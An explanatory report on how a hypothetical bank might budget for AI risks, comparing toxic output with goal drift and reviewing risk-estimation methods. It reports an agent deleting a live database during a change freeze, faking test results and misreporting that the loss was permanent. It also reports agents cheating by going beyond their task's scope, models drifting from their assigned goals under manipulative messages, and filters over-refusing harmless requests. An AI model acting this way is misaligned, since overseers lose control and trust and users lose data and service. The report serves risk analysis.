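The other columns show problems that the budget shares don't. The bank spends $100,000 a year on goal drift, but its spot checks look at one refund at a time and could miss a gradual change over several hundred cases. No single person has to respond if the checks find something. Doubling the budget just to run more of the same checks would achieve little.

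The shares also depend on how the bank divides costs that several safeguards have in common. Suppose the 700,000 dollars for toxic output includes 210,000 for a system that records every chatbot conversation, and the teams working on private data and wrong answers use the recordings just as much. If the bank divides this cost equally among the three failures, each gets 70,000 dollars:

| Failure mode | Original share | Share after dividing the recording costs |
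|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | 35% | 28% |
| Leaks of private data | 25% | 28.5% |
| Discriminatory decisions | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong answers | 12% | 15.5% |
| Goal drift | 5% | 5% |
| Fault in a shared model | 3% | 3% |

Private data now ranks slightly above toxic output, although the bank hasn't changed any of its safeguards. Goal drift and the shared fault rank last under both methods. The bank should choose its method before it compares the shares with the forecast, so that nobody can pick the method that makes the forecast look right.

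## Comparing the evidence on toxic output and goal drift

In the bank's invented inventory, toxic output gets 35 percent of the safeguard budget and goal drift gets 5 percent. Whether that split is a mistake depends partly on what causes each failure, how easily a test finds it, how often current systems produce it, who notices it, and how much harm one case does. Much of the evidence on toxic output comes from public scandals, while the evidence on goal drift comes mostly from simulations.

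### How toxic output became a standard test

Language models learn from enormous collections of text that include insults and slurs, which the models can reproduce. Users can provoke a model into doing this, and its developer can accidentally cause it by changing the instructions the model follows.

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, was an early public failure. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), users needed less than 24 hours to bait it into making racist and antisemitic statements, including praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it down.

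Researchers later built tests that could catch such behavior before a release. In 2020, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. A model completes the openings, and a classifier scores each completion for toxicity. A classifier is a program that learns to sort text by studying labeled examples, in this case comments that people had rated. Developers also use classifiers to remove toxic text from training data or block a reply before the user sees it.

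The bank could cheaply generate and score its 1,000 test messages in an hour. The classifier will make some mistakes, such as flagging a reply that quotes a customer's insult or missing a contemptuous reply with no rude words. A person can settle most doubtful cases by reading them.

### What a low rate means

The rate of harmful output depends heavily on who is using the system. Gray Swan, which tests AI models for safety, held a public contest in November 2026 in which people tried to make models break their rules. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 2.8 percent of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3 percent for the most resistant model to 11.4 percent for the least resistant.

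Those attempts covered more than toxic output, and the participants were trying to defeat the safeguards, so 2.8 percent is a poor estimate of how often a bank's chatbot would insult someone. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded, although they made more than 1,200 attempts each on average. An ordinary customer would presumably get past the safeguards much less often.

If the bank's own tests find almost no toxic output, the bank may be spending too much on the problem, or its safeguards may be working. The low rate fits both explanations, so it helps to look at what happens when a safeguard fails.

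In July 2025, for example, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and produced antisemitic posts. xAI blamed an update that accidentally restored old instructions about how to interpret users' posts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot. Two months earlier, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial and repeated false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI attributed to an unauthorized change to its instructions.

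A company has reasons to blame stray code instead of its general approach. But if xAI's account is right, even nine years after Tay, a small change to a chatbot's instructions can bring back toxic output within hours. The bank therefore can't assume the model's low rate of toxic output is permanent, and it should also run its pre-update test before changing the instructions.

The bank can also measure how much its filter helps by sending the same test messages to two private copies of the chatbot, one with the filter and one without. If the copy without it produces 12 abusive replies and the other produces one, the filter is preventing most of the abuse. If each produces one, the model's training is already preventing it, and the bank may be paying for a filter it doesn't need.

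### The cost of refusing harmless requests

A stricter filter also blocks more harmless messages. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines a request it should have answered. XSTest, a 2023 test for over-refusal, contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. At the bank, a filter might block an answer about a "late payment penalty for a deceased customer" because the words sound threatening.

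Blocking harmless replies by mistake can cost a lot because they vastly outnumber abusive ones. Suppose a bank's chatbot writes a million replies a year, 100 of which would be abusive without a filter, and each harmless reply the filter blocks leads to a phone call that costs the bank $4.

| Filter setting | Abusive replies stopped | Harmless replies blocked | Cost of the extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
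| Off | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Moderate | 95 | 5,000 | $20,000 |
| Strict | 99 | 30,000 | $120,000 |

With the moderate setting, the bank pays about 210 dollars for each abusive reply it stops. Moving to the strict setting stops four more and costs another 100,000 dollars, or 25,000 dollars each. The moderate setting is probably worthwhile, but moving to the strict one is worthwhile only if an abusive reply does at least 25,000 dollars of harm.

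So a low rate can mean both that a safeguard works and that an organization spent too much on the last few percentage points of improvement. The bank's inventory would not show this overspending, because the cost of the calls is in the call center's budget and the customers' wasted time is not in any budget.

### A vivid failure with weak safeguards

Grok's later history is a counterexample to the common claim, which implies that a company should have strong safeguards against the failures that cause public outrage. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could use Grok to undress real people in photos or put them in sexualized positions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the resulting images showed children.

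Vergnolle, who has studied the case under European law, cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. The EU's Digital Services Act required X to assess its service's risks every year, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok, and one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item."

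The size of the team comes from press reports, and other xAI employees may have worked on safety too. Still, xAI had already gone through two scandals over its chatbot's output in 2025 and did not prevent a third, much more harmful one. Vergnolle argues that the company removed or never built the guardrails for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If so, its managers may have fully understood the danger.

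Outsiders noticed the problem. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* dates the scandal in Europe to users' discovery of what Grok could do. The problem continued after it became public. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform in June.

The consequences for the company are still uncertain. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January 2026 that could lead to a fine of 18 million pounds or 10 percent of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026, relaying Deutsche Welle). The European Commission had not finished its investigation by early December. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has asked the High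 Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

None of these figures measures the harm to the people in the images, who would have suffered it even if no regulator had become involved. The bank's chatbot can't edit photos, so its worst case is much milder. "Toxic output" covers both an insult that the bank can settle with an apology and an abusive image that the victim can never fully remove from the internet, so a single average cost for the category would be misleading.

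### How Arike and colleagues measured goal drift

Goal drift has had no comparable public scandal, so researchers have had to create it in simulations. In the experiment that most later work builds on, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made an AI agent the portfolio manager of a fictional investment firm. The agent's standing instructions gave it one goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then traded through a series of simulated quarters, using tools to look up companies and buy and sell shares. The researchers set up the market so that no stock served both goals.

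In the main test, the agent traded for 30 quarters while receiving messages that pushed it toward the other goal. An agent that was supposed to cut emissions might read that its competitors were more profitable, or get emails from unhappy pension funds. None of the messages directly told it to change its goal. If it began to drift, it received articles praising its new strategy.

The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no such messages. For both, they calculated the share of the available money that the agent invested in stocks that fit its goal:

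drift score = share in the baseline run − share under pressure

If the agent invested 80 percent in suitable stocks without pressure and 60 percent with it, the score is 0.2. The score is 0 if the agent did at least as well under pressure, and the maximum is 1. Each result is an average over 20 pairs of runs.

Arike and colleagues tested four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to cut emissions had drift scores between 0.25 and 0.37, while agents told to maximize profits had scores between 0.51 and 0.93. A score of 0.93 means that an agent invested nearly all its money in profitable stocks when left alone, but almost none under pressure. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most in the profit version.

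Drift fell significantly for every model when a few extra sentences in the instructions called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other one completely. The bank could try this inexpensive safeguard on its refund agent today.

It was less effective in another test, where the agent first pursued profits as a temporary step and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right stocks even after 64 quarters, although in the hardest version it did not always sell the old ones. Across the models, agents were more likely to keep unsuitable holdings than to buy new unsuitable ones. The bank could see the same pattern if it told its agent to clear a backlog quickly and then return to normal checks. The agent might handle new claims correctly but never reopen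 the doubtful ones it had approved in a hurry.

Arike and colleagues also tested whether the original instruction has less influence as more text separates it from the agent's current decision. They replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single word fragment, and most of the drift disappeared. They then filled the phase with examples of the agent answering in meaningless sentences, and the drift returned and grew with the number of examples. They conclude that agents drift mainly because they imitate the pattern of their own earlier behavior, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

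The choice between two opposite goals was much simpler than most real work, and the pressure was more persistent than a real agent would usually face. The researchers advise against using the test to compare future models.

### What newer models do

Two follow-ups from 2026 had mixed results. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the trading test with GPT-4o mini and several models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the original kind of pressure, GPT-4o mini still drifted, but the newer models all had drift scores of zero, apart from minor fluctuations.

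The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Several continued its mistake. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further as soon as they took over. Versions that reason before they act resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

That finding matters for any company that passes work between agents. If the bank replaced its refund agent with a better model and gave it the old agent's case history as a guide, the new agent might copy the old one's bad habits. A test that starts with an empty history would miss this.

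Inherited drift was less common in a second simulation, where the agent set the order of patients in an emergency room. In the test with outside pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over. Drift may have been less common because the task was simpler.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on more realistic work. The agents received 12 programming requests in a row and a rule to follow throughout, such as using a faster login check instead of a more secure one. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini followed the faster-login rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke that rule, and all three models almost always obeyed the opposite rule, which favored security.

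Some of this drift might do no harm. An agent that ignores an instruction to skip a security check disobeys its user but may protect the user's customers. In the emergency room, the agent's assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and drifting meant treating the sickest first. A drift score measures how far an agent departs from its instructions, so the bank would need to estimate the damage separately.

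The scores also don't measure how often drift occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the pressure to produce it and tested only models from 2025 or earlier. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*), so tests of newer models could underestimate both drift and toxic output.

Long tasks may not even usually go wrong gradually. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it suddenly fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. The bank's story of slow decline over several hundred refunds is plausible, but so is an abrupt breakdown.

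### Failures that resemble drift

The experiments don't clearly separate drift from manipulation, because much of the drift in the two trading studies and the coding tests came from messages that argued for a different goal. Saebo and colleagues note that anyone who can add comments to a company's code could use the same method on purpose. A customer could also write in a refund claim that a truly helpful agent wouldn't ask for a receipt. If the agent then skips the receipt check, the bank needs protection against hostile messages, but if it does so without such pressure, the bank needs to find out what changed during the task.

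There is less evidence for drift without such pressure. In one of the coding tests, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke a rule more often as the session went on, even when no comments argued against the rule. A second check found no sign that they had planned to break it, so they may simply have failed to follow it.

Cheating on a task is a separate failure. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An agent can cheat in its first minute. Gray Swan's tracker, which went online in December 2026, includes a test that runs agents through 25 scenarios with tempting shortcuts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another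 team was using.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 percent, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance in sampling, so a bank's choice of model could affect the risk that its AI cheats more than many of its other safeguards would. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

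But none of this evidence measures how often goal drift occurs. An agent could pass all 25 scenarios and still lose track of its instructions after 400 refunds. The bank's own example is close to the border between drift and taking a shortcut, since the agent approves whatever closes a case fastest. It counts as drift because the agent applied the policy properly at first. To tell the two apart, the bank has to compare early decisions with late ones.

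A single destructive action can also look like drift, especially after a long session. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent also reportedly produced fake data and test results, and wrongly told him that he couldn't undo the deletion (AI Incident Database).

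Lemkin was able to get his data back, though accounts differ on who restored it. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin did it himself, while a magazine report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. According to The Stack, Replit's instructions for new users already described a way to restore an earlier version of an app and its database.

Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days, so it may have been getting less reliable for some time. But he reported a sudden breach of a clear instruction, with an obvious result, and posted evidence that anyone could understand. The case supports limiting what agents can delete and having a tested way to restore data. It offers little support for the idea that agents gradually abandon their goals, although a manager who hears about it may well group it with other failures as "AI out of control".

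Collections of user reports also favor failures that people can see. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents, none of them verified. About 17 percent involve destructive actions. It lists no category for gradual drift, though some cases could be among the 43 percent labeled "other misalignment." By the site's ratings, about 79 percent of the incidents caused no damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4 percent were severe. Like the databases built from news reports, this collection can't show whether drift is rare or just hard to see.

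### Finding drift and adding up its cost

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that drift emerges gradually from actions that are plausible on their own, and warns that a check at the end of a task may catch it only after much of the work is done.

Comparing decisions from the beginning and end of a run is a better test than the bank's spot checks of single refunds. Suppose the agent wrongly approves 2 percent of refunds early on and 6 percent later. If reviewers check 200 early decisions and 200 late ones, they would expect to find 4 mistakes in the first group and 12 in the second. The difference of four percentage points has a standard error of about two, so chance alone could occasionally produce a gap that large. At ten minutes per decision, the review would take 67 hours and still leave some doubt. The same effort would be far more than enough to settle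 a test for abusive replies.

Even a reliable measure of goal drift might not show what to fix. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two failures that a single drift score combines. In the first, the goal is no longer in the text the agent is working from. In the second, the goal is still there, but the agent loses track of what it applies to. If the refund policy is missing from the text, the bank can reinsert it before every case, but repeating the policy may not help if the agent still has it and applies it to the wrong purchase.

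The cost of drift depends mostly on how long it lasts. If the agent handles 500 refunds a day and wrongly approves an extra 4 percent of them at an average of $60, the bank loses $1,200 a day. The loss reaches $6,000 if someone notices within five days and $108,000 if it takes 90. No single refund exceeds the agent's $100 limit. An insult does most of its damage at once, and the insulted customer has good reason to complain.

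By the same arithmetic, drift could do much more harm in other settings. An overly generous refund agent loses the bank money, but an agent that gradually stops checking medication doses could injure people before anyone notices a pattern. The trading and coding experiments can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

### Vivid, diffuse or new

Toxic output is vivid because it usually leaves a screenshot and an identifiable victim. It is also a familiar problem. Tay failed in public in 2016, and standard tests followed within a few years, but new abilities such as photo editing can create forms of toxic output that those tests don't cover. The harm can also be widespread. Grok's images harmed thousands of people, each of them seriously.

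Goal drift is new in that researchers began to measure it systematically only in 2025, and the tests are still changing. When it happens gradually, it is also diffuse, because many small errors add up and nobody receives an obviously wrong result. The sudden meltdowns in the vending-machine simulation are not diffuse, and a simple alarm on the day's sales might catch them.

These differences give the bank a reason to spend differently on the two failures, regardless of what its managers fear. A standard test and a moderate filter already provide much of the available protection against abusive replies. To guard against drift, the bank first has to pay for a way to measure it. Until it has one, having no known cases is weak evidence that its agent is following the policy.

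## Estimating harm without relying on what comes to mind

The bank can estimate the harm from wrong answers by counting them and working out what they cost customers. This doesn't work for goal drift or a fault in a shared model, because the bank has no recorded cases of either. Someone still has to estimate the harm from these failures, and if that person goes by how likely each one feels, the estimate will reflect the same headlines and clean records that distort attention.

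### Breaking a failure into steps

Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries have long had to estimate the chances of accidents that have rarely or never happened. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods these engineers use. An event tree starts with an initial fault and follows what could happen next, depending on, for example, whether an alarm works. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

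Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt this approach to AI. They calculate the risk of each scenario from three quantities:

expected harm per year = times the sequence starts per year × chance that it runs to the end × harm if it does

One way to estimate harm is to choose scenarios and divide each into steps. Analysts then estimate the risk without AI, decide which test results are relevant to each step, ask experts how much those results should change the estimates, and combine the answers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to cyberattacks. Its estimates of the risk without AI come from data on past attacks, case studies and expert review. Nine security experts then estimated how much AI would help the attackers in one scenario.

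Cyberattacks suit this method because they have recognizable stages and a long history without AI. Murray and colleagues don't claim that it works for more diffuse risks, such as labor market disruption, which build up through cascading effects.

The bank can divide goal drift into steps once it decides which harm it is worried about. Unjustified refunds would cost it about $108,000 even if nobody noticed for 90 days. But the same agent also handles account changes. It could gradually stop checking customers' identities before changing the phone number on an account, and fraudsters could find out.

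| Step | Low estimate | Best estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts to drift during the year | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| The drift reaches its identity checks | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Fraudsters exploit this before the bank notices | 20% | 40% | 70% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives an annual probability of 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 4 percent. If the fraudsters took an average of 5,000 dollars from each of 7,000 accounts, the harm would be 35 million dollars, so the expected harm is 1.4 million dollars a year.

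The bank needs different evidence for each step. Simulations of goal drift show what makes the first step more likely, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. For the third step, the bank can check how long auditors took to notice comparable past events, such as employees skipping identity checks.

Whoever estimates the likelihood of each step also has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. An agent that skips identity checks might also skip the log entries that would reveal the omission, making the third step more likely than it would be with a careless employee. People barely notice when a diagram leaves out causes, so someone who didn't draw up the steps should look for other ways that drift could do harm.

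### Asking several people and recording a range

Most of these figures will depend on expert judgment, which is subject to the usual biases. Touzet and colleagues warn that an expert might give too much weight to a recent, highly publicized failure. They recommend a formal procedure, training in estimating probabilities, and a varied panel of experts.

One such procedure is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested it with 76 people, who predicted 14 future measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of stranded turtles. Each person privately gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best estimate. They then saw their group's estimates, discussed the reasons for them, and privately answered again. The researchers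 averaged the final answers and later compared them with the actual measurements.

The group averages were almost always better than individuals' answers, and the second round improved both. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* explains that members don't have to reach a consensus because their answers are averaged, and that asking for a range reduces overconfidence.

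Suppose five people at the bank estimate the chance that drift, once it starts, will reach the identity checks. Their first answers are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 percent, averaging 20. The person who said 50 explains that the agent uses the same instructions for refunds and account changes, which the others didn't know. Everyone then estimates again, and the answers are 15, 20, 25, 25 and 40 percent, averaging 25. If they had discussed the question before writing down their first estimates, the person who said 50 might have kept quiet.

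The reef experiment is good evidence for the procedure but weaker evidence about estimates of rare AI failures. Scientists regularly measure water temperature, so the participants could draw on past experience, and the researchers could soon check their answers. Nobody can check within a year whether a 4 percent estimate for goal drift was right.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study that applied the procedure to AI test results. The researchers asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of a language model. They told the experts that the chance without a model was 25 percent, then described the hardest task the model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking problems. The experts had seven and a half minutes to estimate,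 five to discuss and two and a half to revise, and they repeated this for five tasks of increasing difficulty.

On average, they put the chance at 30 to 35 percent with the models then available and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Their estimates varied widely. Only seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded two people's answers because they had misunderstood the question. The 25 percent starting figure may also have pulled the estimates toward it. The study is more useful for showing that a test score can inform a risk estimate than for its figures.

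The bank should keep the ranges when it combines the steps. Multiplying all the low estimates for goal drift gives 0.4 percent, and multiplying all the high ones gives 21 percent, but the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a more realistic range by drawing a random value for each step, multiplying the values, and repeating this thousands of times. If each range in the table has a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure, and the errors are unrelated, about 90 percent of the results fall roughly between 1 and 9 percent. The range should be wider if one mistaken belief, such as too much trust in the agent, affected all three estimates.

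The estimate should then change only as much as new evidence warrants. Suppose the bank gives its 4 percent estimate the same weight as having seen one case in 25 years. After five more years without a case, the estimate falls to one in 30, or 3.3 percent. The bank can then worry slightly less about goal drift, but should still keep it on the list.

### How a colored matrix can reverse a ranking

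Many companies use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The color of each cell shows its priority, usually from green for low to red for high. A matrix is quick to fill in and easy to present to a board, but Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that it can give a smaller risk a higher priority than a larger one.

Suppose the bank counts probabilities above 50 percent and losses above 5 million dollars as high. A risk that is low on both gets green, and a risk that is high on only one gets yellow.

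| Risk | Probability | Loss | Color | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% (low) | $4 million (low) | Green | $1.4 million |
| B | 15% (low) | $6 million (high) | Yellow | $0.9 million |

The bank would deal with B first, although A has the larger expected harm. Cox found that such mistakes are especially serious when the more severe risks are less frequent, and that a matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. The bank's failures follow this pattern, since wrong answers are common and cheap, while a fault in a shared model would be rare and very expensive.

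*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives a fuel-leak example from earlier work by Cox and colleagues. One tank spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard would rate the small spills medium and the large one high. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

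Replacing the colors with numbers doesn't solve the problem. Ratings from 1 to 5 only put the categories in order, so a loss rated 4 isn't necessarily twice as large as one rated 2, and multiplying such ratings can produce an arbitrary ranking. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), which summarizes research on the oil and gas industry, reports that some companies give the worst risks the highest numbers and others give them the lowest. Suppose 5 is worst, and one risk scores 5 for probability and 1 for severity while another scores 3 and 2. The products are 5 and 6, so the second risk ranks higher. If the scale is reversed so that 1 is worst, the first risk scores 1 and 5 and the second scores 3 and 4. The products are then 5 and 12, and the first risk ranks higher because a lower product now means a worse risk.

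The top category can also include losses of vastly different sizes. In one matrix that JPT describes, every loss above 20 million dollars is "catastrophic", so a loss of 50 billion would get the same score as one slightly above 20 million.

It is less clear how often this misleads people in practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions in Canada. The more severe infections were much rarer, as his argument requires, but the matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly. The researchers found a reversed ranking only after adding invented cases. However, the low category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They recommend using a matrix to inform a decision but not to determine it.

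A matrix may therefore be good enough to separate trivial risks from serious ones, but it is a poor way to divide a budget, which requires knowing how much larger one risk is than another. If the bank can choose between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", it can usually also write down a range of percentages.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI risks so far. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance.

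The study used the 24 types of risk in the AI Risk Repository. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause worldwide over the next five years.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Less than $10,000 |
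| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The scale also covered harm that is harder to count. For example, a total surveillance state or the global collapse of democracy would rank as catastrophic.

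Experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organizations continue what they already do but add no further AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
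|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, or an AI race | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5 percent, and five stayed above 10 percent: the three in the table, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). Misalignment, the closest category to goal drift, fell from about 17 percent to 9 percent.

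The experts considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable to these risks. They held governance bodies, such as regulators, and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for addressing them. Finance was among the most vulnerable sectors, especially to fraud, attacks on AI systems and AI safety failures.

### Testing the study as a yardstick

If these figures are accurate, the world is in much greater danger than most company budgets imply. But what comes to mind can also influence experts. When all of them chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of the 24 risks, but it ranked twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may explain the difference, or that people had concerns the severity scale didn't capture. The rankings also come from different groups. Everyone could choose any risk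 as a top concern, but only people with relevant expertise rated its severity, and specialists may exaggerate the danger they study.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. Different definitions explain an unknown part of the gap. One tournament counted only events that killed about 800 million people, whereas the Delphi study required a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars. The financial threshold may be easier to reach than it appears. Saeri and colleagues raised it from 10 billion dollars because some risks already cost more than that each year. If experts added up losses over five years, 20 billion dollars a year worldwide would reach the threshold.

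Saeri and colleagues also point out that subject experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. They note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The intervals in the table don't account for either problem, because they only show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, who could all make the same mistake.

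Dividing AI risk into 24 categories creates another problem. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

If the same events accounted for all 18, the combined probability could be as low as 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined probability, and they warn against inferring one. Some categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon, so adding the two figures would count one disaster twice. A long list may also raise the total because naming each danger draws attention to it, as naming the causes did in the experiment with the car that wouldn't start.

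Like a risk matrix, the average severity scores can give the same rating to risks with very different expected costs. A risk that is certain to be severe gets a 4, and so does one with equal chances of being substantial or catastrophic. But the first would cost at most 10 billion dollars, while the second has an expected cost of at least 50 billion. The differences between the top five averages are also far too small to be meaningful.

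Some findings are more reliable than the exact percentages. Weapons and cyberattacks, centralization of power, and dangerous capabilities ranked near the top in both severity and concern, so the result doesn't depend on a single way of asking. The experts also expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce every risk. A catastrophic risk can matter even if the experts greatly overestimated its probability. If 21 percent is 50 times too high, the true figure is about 0.4 percent, and a 0.4 percent chance of losing 100 billion dollars is still an expected loss of 400 million dollars.

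The bank can use the study to check whether its list leaves out a serious risk, but it shouldn't copy the percentages, because they cover what might happen anywhere in the world over five years. A 17 percent chance of catastrophic misalignment is almost no help in estimating how often one bank's agent will skip an identity check.

### A checklist with 64 factors

Another approach is to ask for observable facts before any probability. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, propose a list of 64 factors that could make a failure more likely or more harmful. For example, before estimating how likely a discrimination incident is, a team would first check whether anyone has tested the system for bias, how varied the affected population is, and whether similar incidents have happened before.

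The factors are then converted into ratings from 1 to 5. A risk starts at 1 and gains a point for each relevant factor. If a system has many users and holds data that is both sensitive and valuable, the impact of a data leak gets a 4. The final score combines three ratings:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

Murphy and Matthews argue that a fixed list makes people rely less on memorable examples and first impressions, and that it forces optimistic teams to document reasons for concern. This is plausible, because a manager who has never heard of goal drift might still have to record that an agent acts without supervision. An auditor can also check a written answer.

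The scoring is much less convincing. It multiplies ratings that only show an order, which is the mistake Krisper criticizes. Any risk with perfect controls scores zero, so a team can make a dangerous system look harmless by giving its own safeguards a 5. Each factor also adds one point regardless of its size, and a risk with four relevant factors gets the same maximum rating as one with nine. Murphy and Matthews describe the rule as a guideline that assessors can adjust, but adjustments bring back the personal judgment the list was meant to reduce.

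The list could also introduce its own bias, because one factor is how often similar incidents have happened, which favors failures that people notice. Toxic output would gain a point for its documented history, while goal drift might gain none because nobody has looked for it.

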